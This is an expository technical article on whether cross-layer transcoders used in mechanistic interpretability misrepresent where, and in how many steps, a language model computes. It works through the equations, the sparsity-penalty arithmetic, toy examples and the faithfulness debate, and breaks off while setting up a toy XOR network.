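# Whether cross-layer transcoders misrepresent where and in how many steps a model computes

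## How a cross-layer transcoder produces a graph of a model's steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a sparse neural network trained to imitate part of a language model. Researchers use it to draw what the model did on one prompt as a graph of separate, readable steps. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Anthropic presented it in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), applying it to an 18-layer research model and to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

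Others soon adopted the method. An August 2025 joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode describes similar graphs for several small open models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released free software and used it to train a CLT for a model of about a billion parameters in 17 hours on one eight-GPU machine.

Readers use such a graph to tell at which layer the model did a piece of the work and how many steps it took to get from the prompt to the answer. Critics of the CLT argue that the graph can misrepresent both.

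### The network and its features

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, keeps a running vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its input. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the stream as the MLP of layer $\ell$ reads it and $y^{\ell}$ for what that MLP adds. Then

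$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell} + \text{(what attention adds in layer } \ell+1).$$

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything added up to that point. A late layer can therefore use a result from a much earlier layer directly.

Neurons are the natural units of an MLP layer, but they are poor units for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent different concepts must then overlap, and each neuron contributes to many of them.

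Transcoders are one answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced an MLP layer with a much wider one whose units rarely fire. Given the same input $x$, the wide layer predicts the original's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each unit of the wide layer is a feature. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, fixes what it responds to, and its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, fixes what it adds when active. Training minimizes the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and the true output, with a penalty on activity so that few features fire on any one token. The average number that do fire is known as L0. In the good case each feature stands for a single concept. A set of these networks,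 one for each layer and each predicting only its own layer's output, is a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also finds sparse features, but it reconstructs its own input. To follow one of its features through an MLP layer to the next layer, an analyst still has to go through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder feature bypasses those neurons because it reads the MLP's input and writes to its output. Dunefsky and colleagues show that its direct contribution to a later feature on the same token is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is the same on every prompt, and the calculation is simple enough to make tracing circuits of features practical.

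### Why let a feature write to many layers

Similar features recur in layer after layer, so a graph with a node for each becomes long and repetitive. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary model. Two features are present in the residual stream by layer $L$, the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate autoencoders at each layer would find 13 features, whereas a dictionary shared between the layers would need only three. Most of the arrows between the 13 features would show only that a feature causes itself one layer later.

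That example concerns autoencoders on the residual stream, which have to reconstruct everything in the stream. A transcoder reconstructs only what an MLP adds, so it needs no feature to reproduce a concept that merely stays in the stream. The remaining repetition in PLT graphs comes from MLP layers that write the same thing again.

In many models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially in length from the first layer to the last. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so an early result becomes a smaller part of what later layers read unless the model repeatedly strengthens it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in their 18-layer model and call this repeated strengthening amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder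 (CLT) graph had Copenhagen features only at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read and less easily broken. If the transcoder for one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature, the PLT path breaks there and an analyst can't trace it further back.

The other motive is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute one feature as if they were one large MLP. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two consecutive layers are almost parallel branches, because both add to the same stream, except that the later one also receives what the earlier one wrote. A model with more layers than a computation needs might well spread a single step over two of them, and it would then be right to describe that step with one feature.

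A shared feature loses little if the later layer doesn't use what the earlier layer wrote, or only strengthens it. But if the later layer turns the earlier result into something new, the two layers perform two steps, and a shared feature hides one of them. The 2024 evidence did not separate these cases. Most of the shared features in that work were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side, often fading gradually. This pattern fits cross-layer superposition, but it fits equally well with one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it.

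### What a CLT computes

A CLT keeps the transcoder's encoder and gives every feature more decoders. Each feature has one read layer, where it takes its input, and can have many write layers: the read layer itself and all those after it. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big).$$

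JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ draws on the features of that layer and of every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what features that read at $\ell'$ contribute to the output at $\ell$. A single feature may therefore write one vector at layer 3 and quite a different one at layer 9. What it cannot do is vary the two independently, since both scale with the same activation. Training fits all layers at once, by minimizing the reconstruction loss

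$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \big\rVert^{2}$$

together with a sparsity penalty.

Setting every decoder matrix with $\ell' < \ell$ to zero would turn the CLT into a set of PLTs. These extra matrices add parameters. Anthropic's research model has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices, while PLTs would need 17. The largest CLT for that model had ten million features, an L0 of 88, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7 percent.

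PLTs also remain in use. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally did better on GPT-2 at a given sparsity, even with similar numbers of parameters, but they describe PLTs as not dramatically worse. They compared the two using the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than reconstruction errors. A higher score means a more complete graph, but a feature that merges two steps can score as well as two features that keep them separate.

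### From the transcoder to the graph

The first step is to use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which is the original model with each MLP output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Attention works as before. With the largest CLT for the research model, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts, chosen because the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. On the other half, errors built up across layers and changed the result. A slightly wrong output at one layer alters the residual stream at the next, so the CLT then receives inputs unlike those in its training data.

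For the study of a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the denominators of its normalization steps, and they hold both fixed from then on. They also record, for every layer and token, how far the CLT's prediction missed the true MLP output, and add the difference

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

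back as a constant. With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear operations left are the features' own thresholds.

An attribution graph is a picture of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Its edges are linear effects. Take a source feature $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$. The edge between them is

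$$A_{s\to t} \;=\; a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\,\ell\to\ell_t}\, u_t .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J$ includes all the linear routes from the source to the target, through the residual stream and through frozen attention. The edge is the source's activation times the summed effect of its writes from its read layer up to the layer before the target's, since later writes can't affect the target. When source and target are on the same token and attention isn't involved, the formula reduces to the activation times a dot product, as with PLTs, except that the source's decoder vectors for the intervening layers are summed first.

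The edges into a feature sum to exactly the value its threshold applies to. The graph therefore fully explains why each feature fired in the local model, except that error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence from them can't be traced further back. The graph doesn't explain attention. If a model repeats a name because it attended to an earlier mention, the graph shows that information came from that mention but not why the model attended to it.

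A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Anthropic prunes it by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand and usually publish a diagram of these groups.

### Where, and in how many steps

For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the open model Gemma-2-2B first activates features for Texas and then features that promote the answer Austin. Other paths in the same graph run straight from Dallas to Austin. The Texas node is the evidence that the model works out the state before the capital, and without it the answer would look like plain recall.

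A simplified version of the case has three MLP layers, one token, and no attention or normalization. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". The residual stream starts as $a$. The first MLP adds $b$ if the stream contains $a$, and the second adds $c$ if the stream contains $b$. The third amplifies $c$ by adding it again if it is already present. So the model takes two real steps, and the stream ends as $a + b + 2c$. We define the model's score for Austin as the final coefficient of $c$, which is 2.

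Three different transcoders can reproduce all of these MLP outputs without any error:

| Transcoder | Features and what they write | Features on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| PLT | one at layer 1 writes $b$; one at layer 2 writes $c$; one at layer 3 writes $c$ | 3 |
| CLT that keeps Texas | one at layer 1 writes $b$; one at layer 2 writes $c$ to layers 2 and 3 | 2 |
| CLT that merges | one at layer 1 writes $b$ to layer 1 and $c$ to layers 2 and 3 | 1 |

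Each feature on a path counts as one step because it applies one nonlinearity. Passing through the residual stream or frozen attention is linear, so it adds no steps. By this measure, the PLT graph is one step too long because it includes the amplification as a step, and the first CLT's graph has the right number. The second CLT's graph has a merged step, which is a single step that stands for two dependent steps in the model. Anthropic lists shorter paths among the main advantages of CLT graphs, and they are an advantage in cases like the first CLT's.

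The edges into the output sum to 2 in all three graphs, so the merger can't be detected from the final score. In the PLT graph, the features at layers 2 and 3 each have an edge of 1 to the output. In the first CLT's graph, the layer-2 feature writes $c$ twice and has a single edge of 2. In the merged graph, the layer-1 feature writes $b + 2c$, and because $b$ is at right angles to $c$, the feature's edge to the output is also 2.

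The graph places each node at its read layer. This convention is imprecise even in the good case, because half of what the first CLT's Austin feature writes arrives at layer 3. In the merged graph it is misleading. Austin appears to come from layer 1 when layer 2 retrieves it, so the step is misplaced as well as merged. The edge does not help correct this, since it shows only the total of the writes at all layers. A read at layer 1 does establish that the stream already contained enough information there to predict the later outputs. Here it contained the word Dallas, which is enough to predict Austin, but the model had not yet computed Austin.

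A feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum, which limits what it can compute alone. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with addition. If a feature's input is just a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, a feature that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so it cannot respond only to the sum 5. Several features in parallel, each covering a few combinations, can together recognize the sum in a single step.

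### An exact match and what it leaves open

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly on the prompt for which it was built. This match is no evidence for the graph, because the error term is defined as whatever the CLT got wrong, so $\hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$ holds for any transcoder. Even an untrained transcoder would match, with its error nodes carrying nearly the whole computation. Small error terms are better evidence, since they show that the features account for most of the MLPs' output. But the merged graph in the three-layer sketch is wrong even though every error term is zero.

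Ameisen and colleagues say plainly that the match "does not guarantee" a shared mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, the kind that agrees with a function near one point and drifts away from it further off. Their name for what is missing is mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement works by the same mechanism as the original, and they test it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing what follows. In the sketch, the test is to erase $b$ from the stream after layer 1. The original then never finds Austin, and its score drops from 2 to 0. The PLT and the first CLT drop to 0 as well. The merged CLT stays at 2, because none of its features ever reads $b$. (On real models, Anthropic found fair agreement one layer after a disturbance and much less several layers on.)

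Anthropic has two reasons to hope that its CLTs don't merge steps in this way. They train on broad data, and they have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, which is a much tighter constraint than reproducing the model's final answer. The second reason is not enough, because the merged CLT in the sketch meets that constraint perfectly. Broader data would help more. If some prompts mentioned Texas without Dallas, the merged feature would be inactive on them while the model still output "Austin", so the CLT would need another feature for those prompts. But it could still use the merged feature on prompts that mention Dallas.

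When Lindsey and colleagues proposed features that read at one layer and write to later ones in 2024, they warned that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Ameisen and colleagues repeated the warning with an example. In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph shows none of this interaction. They call the CLT unfaithful here to the extent that the interaction also occurs in the model itself. The PLT graph cannot establish whether it does, because a PLT is also a replacement for the original model.

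*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a CLT can rewrite "deep multi-hop circuits into sums of shallow single-hop circuits", and that the usual sparsity penalties can push it to do so. If that is right, a graph can show one early step where the original model took several at different layers, and it then describes the replacement model rather than the original.

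## Theory: how one feature can stand in for several steps, and why training permits it

Whether a CLT feature that writes to several layers is a fair description depends on what those layers did for one another in the original network. Two consecutive MLP layers at one token position are enough to show this. Without attention or normalization, they compute

$$y^{1}=f_1(x^{1}),\qquad y^{2}=f_2(x^{1}+y^{1}).$$

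Layer 2 reads the stream that layer 1 read, plus whatever layer 1 added. Its output therefore has two parts:

$$y^{2}=f_2(x^{1})+\big[f_2(x^{1}+y^{1})-f_2(x^{1})\big].$$

The term before the bracket is what layer 2 would have added if layer 1 had written nothing. The bracket is how much layer 1's output changed what layer 2 added.

### Amplification, cross-layer superposition and chains

In cross-layer superposition the bracket is close to zero. Suppose forty neurons jointly detect a date, twenty in each of two layers, and all forty work from the original stream. Some of them sit one layer later only by accident, so a CLT feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to both layers correctly represents the computation as a single step.

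In both amplification and a chain, the bracket is nearly everything that layer 2 adds. The difference is that in amplification it is only more of what layer 1 already wrote, while in a chain it is something new. The Dallas sketch contains a chain followed by an amplification. Layer 2 turns Texas into "say Austin", and layer 3 repeats "say Austin".

| Case | What the later layer adds if it never receives the earlier layer's output | What the later layer normally adds | Effect of using one CLT feature for both layers |
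|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer superposition | the same as before | its share of the joint feature | correct as one step |
| Amplification | little or nothing | more of the same feature | removes a repetition, hides a dependence |
| Chain | little or nothing | a new feature | merges two steps |

Real layers can mix these. In the Gemma graph for the Dallas prompt, some paths go through Texas and others go directly from Dallas to Austin, so a layer's contribution to "Austin" may depend only partly on Texas.

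A CLT can fit all three cases equally well. With no attention between the two layers, $y^{2}$ equals $f_2(x^{1}+f_1(x^{1}))$, which is a function of $x^{1}$ alone whether or not layer 2 used what layer 1 wrote. A feature that reads $x^{1}$ can therefore learn to write both outputs, and we cannot tell from its decoder vectors whether one output caused the other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing interventions on cross-layer features, that in the original model, what a feature reconstructs at layer 2 may have been a cause of what it reconstructs at layer 3.

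The spread of a feature's writes over layers doesn't show how many layers helped compute it, either. *fmxcoders*, a paper on crosscoders (sparse dictionaries trained on several layers at once), found that decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, while only one or two layers, on average, effectively drove each feature's activation. A CLT feature reads from a single layer by design, and it can write to every later layer without any of them having helped compute it.

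### What a difference in direction shows

Critics of the CLT propose a simple test for a chain. If the earlier layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to the later layer's output, they argue, the later layer has transformed an intermediate result rather than just reinforced it. They regard this as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. The test works in the Dallas sketch, where $b$ (Texas) is orthogonal to $c$ ("say Austin"), while the two writes of $c$ are parallel.

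In real models the direction of a feature is less stable than this. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and followed the decoder vectors of single features from layer to layer. The directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features persisted through the whole model while their direction changed quickly. The group also compared the stream before an MLP with that MLP's output. When a feature was present in both, its two directions were only weakly correlated. MLP layers seemed to them to relay many features without any nonlinear change, but in a different direction. Under the direction test, such a relay would count as a new step.

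That evidence is ambiguous because a crosscoder treats two directions as one feature if they are active on the same inputs. If a model computes $c$ if and only if it has computed $b$, a crosscoder will represent the chain from $b$ to $c$ as a single feature whose direction drifts. So some of the observed drift may be relaying, and some may be real steps that the crosscoder has merged.

The test can also miss a step. Suppose layer 1 writes a weak "French" signal for a word that exists in both French and English, and layer 2 strengthens the signal only if the neighbouring words are French too. Both layers write in the same direction, but layer 2 performs a separate step by combining the weak signal with evidence from the neighbouring words. If one layer-1 feature covers both writes, the graph leaves out that step.

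Orthogonality is also weak evidence because it is so common. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. Two layers that work in parallel from the original stream can easily write unrelated directions without either depending on the other. A difference in direction doesn't show whether one output depends on the other, which is a causal question. The critics accept this, and their preferred causal test is to cut the connection between the layers and see whether the behaviour persists. Even with both tests, a relay along a new axis would be mistaken for a chain, because the later layer does depend on the earlier one and does write in a new direction. To tell a relay from a chain, an analyst has to find inputs on which one of the two results occurs without the other.

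### Replacing the model one step at a time

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic offered with low confidence, contrasts transcoders with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders describe what a network represents. If their features are interpretable and account for the activations, they are a valid description of what the activations contain. Transcoders describe what a network computes, and they can have interpretable features and low error while computing the output in a different way from the network, which may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

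Olah argues that a transcoder can diverge from the model only so far, because it replaces the model "one step at a time". Each transcoder has to predict its layer's true output after a single nonlinearity. He compares this with sorting algorithms. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that also have the same memory contents after every operation are probably the same algorithm. The limit isn't strict, though. He built a small absolute-value network, and a transcoder trained on it learned a mechanism the network did not have.

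For a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the argument fixes the layer at which a computation happens but not fully which inputs it uses. In the Dallas sketch, the stream entering layer 2 is $a+b$, which contains both Dallas and Texas. A PLT feature at layer 2 could read Dallas, not Texas, and still write $c$ perfectly. The PLT's graph would then go from Dallas to Austin in one step, though at the correct layer. But the PLT gains nothing by this, because it has to activate a feature at layer 2 either way, and a feature that reads Texas also works for Houston and San Antonio.

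Cross-layer writing weakens the argument much more. The CLT's prediction for layer 2 is

$$\hat{y}^{2}=W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to2}\,a^{1}+W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to2}\,a^{2}.$$

The activations $a^{1}$ depend only on $x^{1}$, so if $a^{2}$ is zero, the CLT has predicted layer 2's output without using layer 2's input. In the sorting comparison, the examiner still checks the memory after every operation, but the program may now fill in all the later memory states during its first operation. The states will match, but this no longer shows that the program computed each state from the one before.

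Having to match every MLP output still forces a CLT to write $b$ at layer 1, even if it merges the steps. A CLT that predicted only the final answer could leave Texas out altogether. An analyst who examined the merged feature's decoder vectors layer by layer would find Texas at layer 1 and Austin afterwards. The attribution graph hides this, because both writes belong to one node.

A single feature also must write its outputs in fixed proportions. If the amount of $b$ varies from prompt to prompt while $c$ is either fully present or absent, one feature can't fit both. Several features together can, but they may all still read at layer 1. Fixed proportions make it harder to merge a chain into one feature, but they don't force the CLT to place the second step at the layer where the model computes it.

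The critics cite the universal approximation theorem to argue that a CLT could predict a lot from an early layer in this way. The theorem says that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can approximate a very large class of functions, and the features that read at an early layer form such a network. But the theorem guarantees only that some width is enough, and that width may be enormous. A one-step solution to addition, for example, needs separate features for different combinations of numbers. A CLT has a limited number of features, so it can't replace every deep computation with a table of cases, though it might do so for the common ones.

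### Two limits that follow from the equations

The CLT's equations imply the two limits below on where and how merging can happen. These limits are deductions, not experimental findings.

The sum for $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ includes only features that read at layer $\ell$ or earlier, so if a CLT credits an MLP output to the wrong layer, it must be an earlier one. Deeper MLPs have more earlier layers to which their output can be wrongly credited. In Anthropic's research model, features that reconstruct the first MLP layer's output can read at only one layer, while those that reconstruct the last layer's output can read at any of 17.

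This makes a late feature stronger evidence of location than an early one. If a feature reads at layer 12, the MLP outputs it explains come from layer 12 or later. But the concept it represents may have appeared earlier. If the CLT misses the layer-5 output that introduces Texas, leaving it in an error term, and a feature captures only the amplification at layer 12, Texas can then seem to appear seven layers late, even though the CLT has assigned no MLP output to the wrong layer. A concentration of active features in early layers also isn't enough to show that steps were merged, because a CLT that merges only amplifications would shift activity toward early layers too.

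The other limit is that a feature reads the stream at one token position and writes only to MLP outputs at that same position. In the Dallas prompt, the model might compute "Texas" on the word "Dallas", move the result to the last word by attention, and retrieve "Austin" there. No feature on the last word can predict "Austin" from Dallas until attention has brought some information about Dallas to that position. A feature on the word "Dallas" can affect the last word only through attention.

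Merging is still possible in some circumstances:

- The model may complete both steps on the word "Dallas" and then move the finished answer. Attention then does nothing to separate the steps.
- One attention layer may bring Dallas to the last word and a later one may bring Texas. A feature that reads between the two can write "Austin" to later layers before the result that the model actually uses has arrived.
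- The same attention layer may copy both Dallas and Texas. A feature on the last word can then read the copied Dallas and ignore Texas, as the PLT feature described above could.

The last of these needs as many active features as a faithful description: one on "Dallas" to write Texas there, and one on the last word to write Austin. Attention therefore not only restricts what a feature can read but often removes what the CLT would gain from merging steps, because the CLT needs an active feature at each position anyway. Chains that run within one position are more vulnerable to merging.

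### What an extra write costs

The gain comes from the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues add to the reconstruction loss

$$L_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(\kappa\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the features that read at layer $\ell$, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\kappa$ sets how quickly it levels off. The vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of a feature, laid end to end. By Pythagoras, its length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to $n$ layers, the length of the whole is $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single write.

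From this the critics conclude that $n$ writes by one feature cost about $\sqrt{n}$, while $n$ separate features cost $n$. That is right for the quantity inside the tanh, and close to right for the penalty when that quantity is small. The tanh function levels off at 1, however, so for a strongly active feature further writes are cheaper still. Let $s$ be the value of $\kappa$ times decoder length times activation for a single write. The penalties, before multiplication by $\lambda$, are:

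| Equal writes | One feature, $s=2$ | Separate features, $s=2$ | One feature, $s=0.1$ | Separate features, $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 1.928 | 0.140 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 3.856 | 0.197 | 0.399 |
| 17 | 1.000 | 16.388 | 0.390 | 1.694 |

At $s=2$, a feature's first write adds 0.964 to the penalty. A second write by the same feature adds 0.029, while a new feature for the same job adds another 0.964, about 33 times as much. At $s=0.1$, the first write adds 0.100, a second by the same feature adds 0.041, and a new feature adds another 0.100. Reusing the active feature still adds less than using a new one, but the ratio is only about two and a half.

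Long-range features benefit even more when their writes are unequal in length. A second write one tenth as long as the first increases the total length by only half a percent, because the total is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. A feature can therefore make small contributions at many later layers while adding very little to its total length.

The same arithmetic applies to the three transcoders for the Dallas sketch. With every write at $s=2$, the PLT uses three features and has a penalty of 2.892. The CLT that keeps Texas uses two features, one of which writes twice, and has a penalty of 1.957. The merging CLT uses one feature with three writes and has a penalty of 0.998. At $s=0.1$ the penalties are 0.299, 0.240 and 0.171, in the same order. All three transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs perfectly, so the merging CLT has the lowest total loss on this prompt. At $s=2$,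 combining the two "say Austin" writes lowers the penalty by 0.935 and only removes an amplification. Absorbing Texas lowers it by a further 0.959 but hides a real step. The penalty has no term that distinguishes the harmless merger from the harmful one.

Some CLTs replace this penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features and turns the rest off. Under TopK, extra writes carry no penalty, and merging steps into one feature lets another feature stay active.

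The penalty could use the sum of the separate lengths instead of the length of the concatenated vector. In 2024 Lindsey and colleagues considered both options for crosscoders and used the sum in their experiments. They noted that the concatenated version gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active features in the whole model, while the sum is better for finding features specific to one layer. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues faced the same choice in crosscoders that compare two models. Summing the lengths encouraged features that belong to only one model, while using the joint length did not produce such features. They compared models, not layers, and their penalty had no tanh, but their results suggest that the choice of length can change which features a dictionary learns.

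For strongly active features, the levelling off of tanh matters more than the square root. Summing the lengths inside the tanh would raise the penalty for the second write only from 0.029 to 0.035 at $s=2$, but from 0.041 to 0.098 at $s=0.1$, which is almost the penalty for a new feature.

### Why broader data may not remove the incentive

Anthropic relies on broad training data to discourage merged steps. Such data includes prompts that mention Texas without Dallas, so the CLT has to learn a second feature that reads Texas at layer 2 and writes "say Austin". This feature would normally fire on a Dallas prompt too, because the original model has written Texas to the residual stream by then. The CLT would then incur a sparsity penalty for both features and write "say Austin" twice.

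The CLT can avoid this by giving the Texas feature a negative weight on Dallas, so that it fires when Texas is present and Dallas is not. The merged feature handles Dallas alone, every reconstruction is exact on both kinds of prompt, and the penalty on Dallas prompts stays at 0.998. This is an example of feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases and the general feature no longer fires on them. Ameisen and colleagues describe the phenomenon and give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

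Absorption should be more likely for common inputs than for rare ones. Dallas appears often enough in training text for the transcoder to learn a Dallas feature that writes directly to Austin. A small Texas town may not, in which case the transcoder would reach Austin in two steps, through the general Texas feature. The Dallas graph could therefore look shallower than the small town's even if the model treats the two places alike. The same reasoning suggests that steps are especially likely to be merged for memorized passages, because they recur word for word. Shallow graphs are also hardest to interpret for these passages, since the model may really have stored them as lookups.

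A trained CLT can keep successive steps separate even when it could merge them, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* doesn't claim otherwise. In Anthropic's graph for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the two numbers feed a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". That feature feeds one for sums ending in 5, which feeds one for sums ending in 95. The combination feature could have written the next feature's outputs itself with little added penalty. Other pressures in training, such as the need to fit outputs that vary independently or the shortage of features for rare combinations, can outweigh the incentive to merge. The equations don't determine how often this happens.

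### The case for merging

Defenders of cross-layer features can argue that the repetition these features remove is real. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers, and it achieved a substantially lower loss than separate autoencoders for each layer with the same total number of features. They took this as a sign of a good deal of redundant structure across layers. An analyst could try to remove the redundancy after training separate dictionaries by grouping features that behave alike, but the groups are hard to find because the dictionaries differ at random and feature directions drift between layers. A cross-layer dictionary does the grouping during training.

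The argument is strong where the later layers only repeat an earlier result. Olah separates two complaints about transcoders that people often conflate. The first is that they are not simple. They may describe a mechanism correctly but in more pieces than necessary, as when a PLT graph shows seven Copenhagen features in a row. Olah thinks this makes the mechanism harder to understand. The second is that they are not faithful, which he considers more serious because it affects whether the explanation is true. A CLT graph without Texas has this second problem, and its brevity doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the model worked out the state.

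Even when a CLT merges only an amplification, some information is lost. In the original network, erasing the concept after layer 1 leaves layer 2 with nothing to amplify. The CLT feature activates before the erasure and still writes the concept at layer 2, so the concept returns. This loss is acceptable for finding out which concepts matter, but not for planning to remove a concept from the model at a particular layer.

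### Whether faithfulness matters apart from prediction

One objection to this whole complaint is that an unfaithful graph does harm only if it leads to wrong predictions about the model's behavior on new inputs. On this view, anyone who claims that a CLT is unfaithful should find an input outside the training data on which the replacement and the original give different outputs, and check whether a PLT does better. If a one-step CLT gave the right answer on every possible input, it would be hard to see what was wrong with it.

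The critics agree that a faithful replacement should hold up on new data, but they think faithfulness requires more than that. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the long multiplication taught in school. Both give the correct answer for every pair of numbers, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. The critics argue that the purpose of a CLT is to teach people how the model solved the task, and that perfect reconstruction doesn't achieve this. The other side replies that the definition of "faithfulness" matters little and that wrong predictions are the only reason to care about it.

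The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. A merged graph usually makes a wrong prediction somewhere, because the intermediate result can arrive by another route or fail to arrive. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that a CLT with no error on its training data may have learned a different function from the model's, and may then make large errors elsewhere. On an unfamiliar prompt where the merger fails, the analyst can see the failure because the error nodes grow. On familiar prompts, where the merger works, the errors stay small, so the graph looks most trustworthy there.

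Mechanism also matters because people change models after studying them, and tests on new inputs don't cover those changes. Suppose developers retrain a model to believe that the capital of Texas is Houston. If the model answers the Dallas question by way of Texas, the new belief should carry over to Dallas, San Antonio and every other Texas city, but if it has stored a separate answer for each city, the old answers may remain. Two models that differ in this way could agree on every input before the retraining, so the developers would need a correct account of their steps to predict the result.

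## Toy networks whose true steps are known

A CLT's graph can be checked against the true steps of a small network with hand-set weights, because those steps are known, as they are not for a language model. The equations show that a CLT could merge two dependent steps and that the sparsity penalty may favour this. A network of five neurons is enough to test, for one case, whether training produces such a CLT.

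### A Boolean function in two steps

The experiment in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{ AND }\ (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

Each of the four inputs is either $+1$ (true) or $-1$ (false). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

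$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Neuron $e$ fires if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ fires if $b$ is true and $a$ is false, so exactly one of them fires when the first XOR holds. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for the second XOR. The sum $e+f+g+h$ therefore counts how many XORs hold, and subtracting 1 leaves a positive number only when both do.

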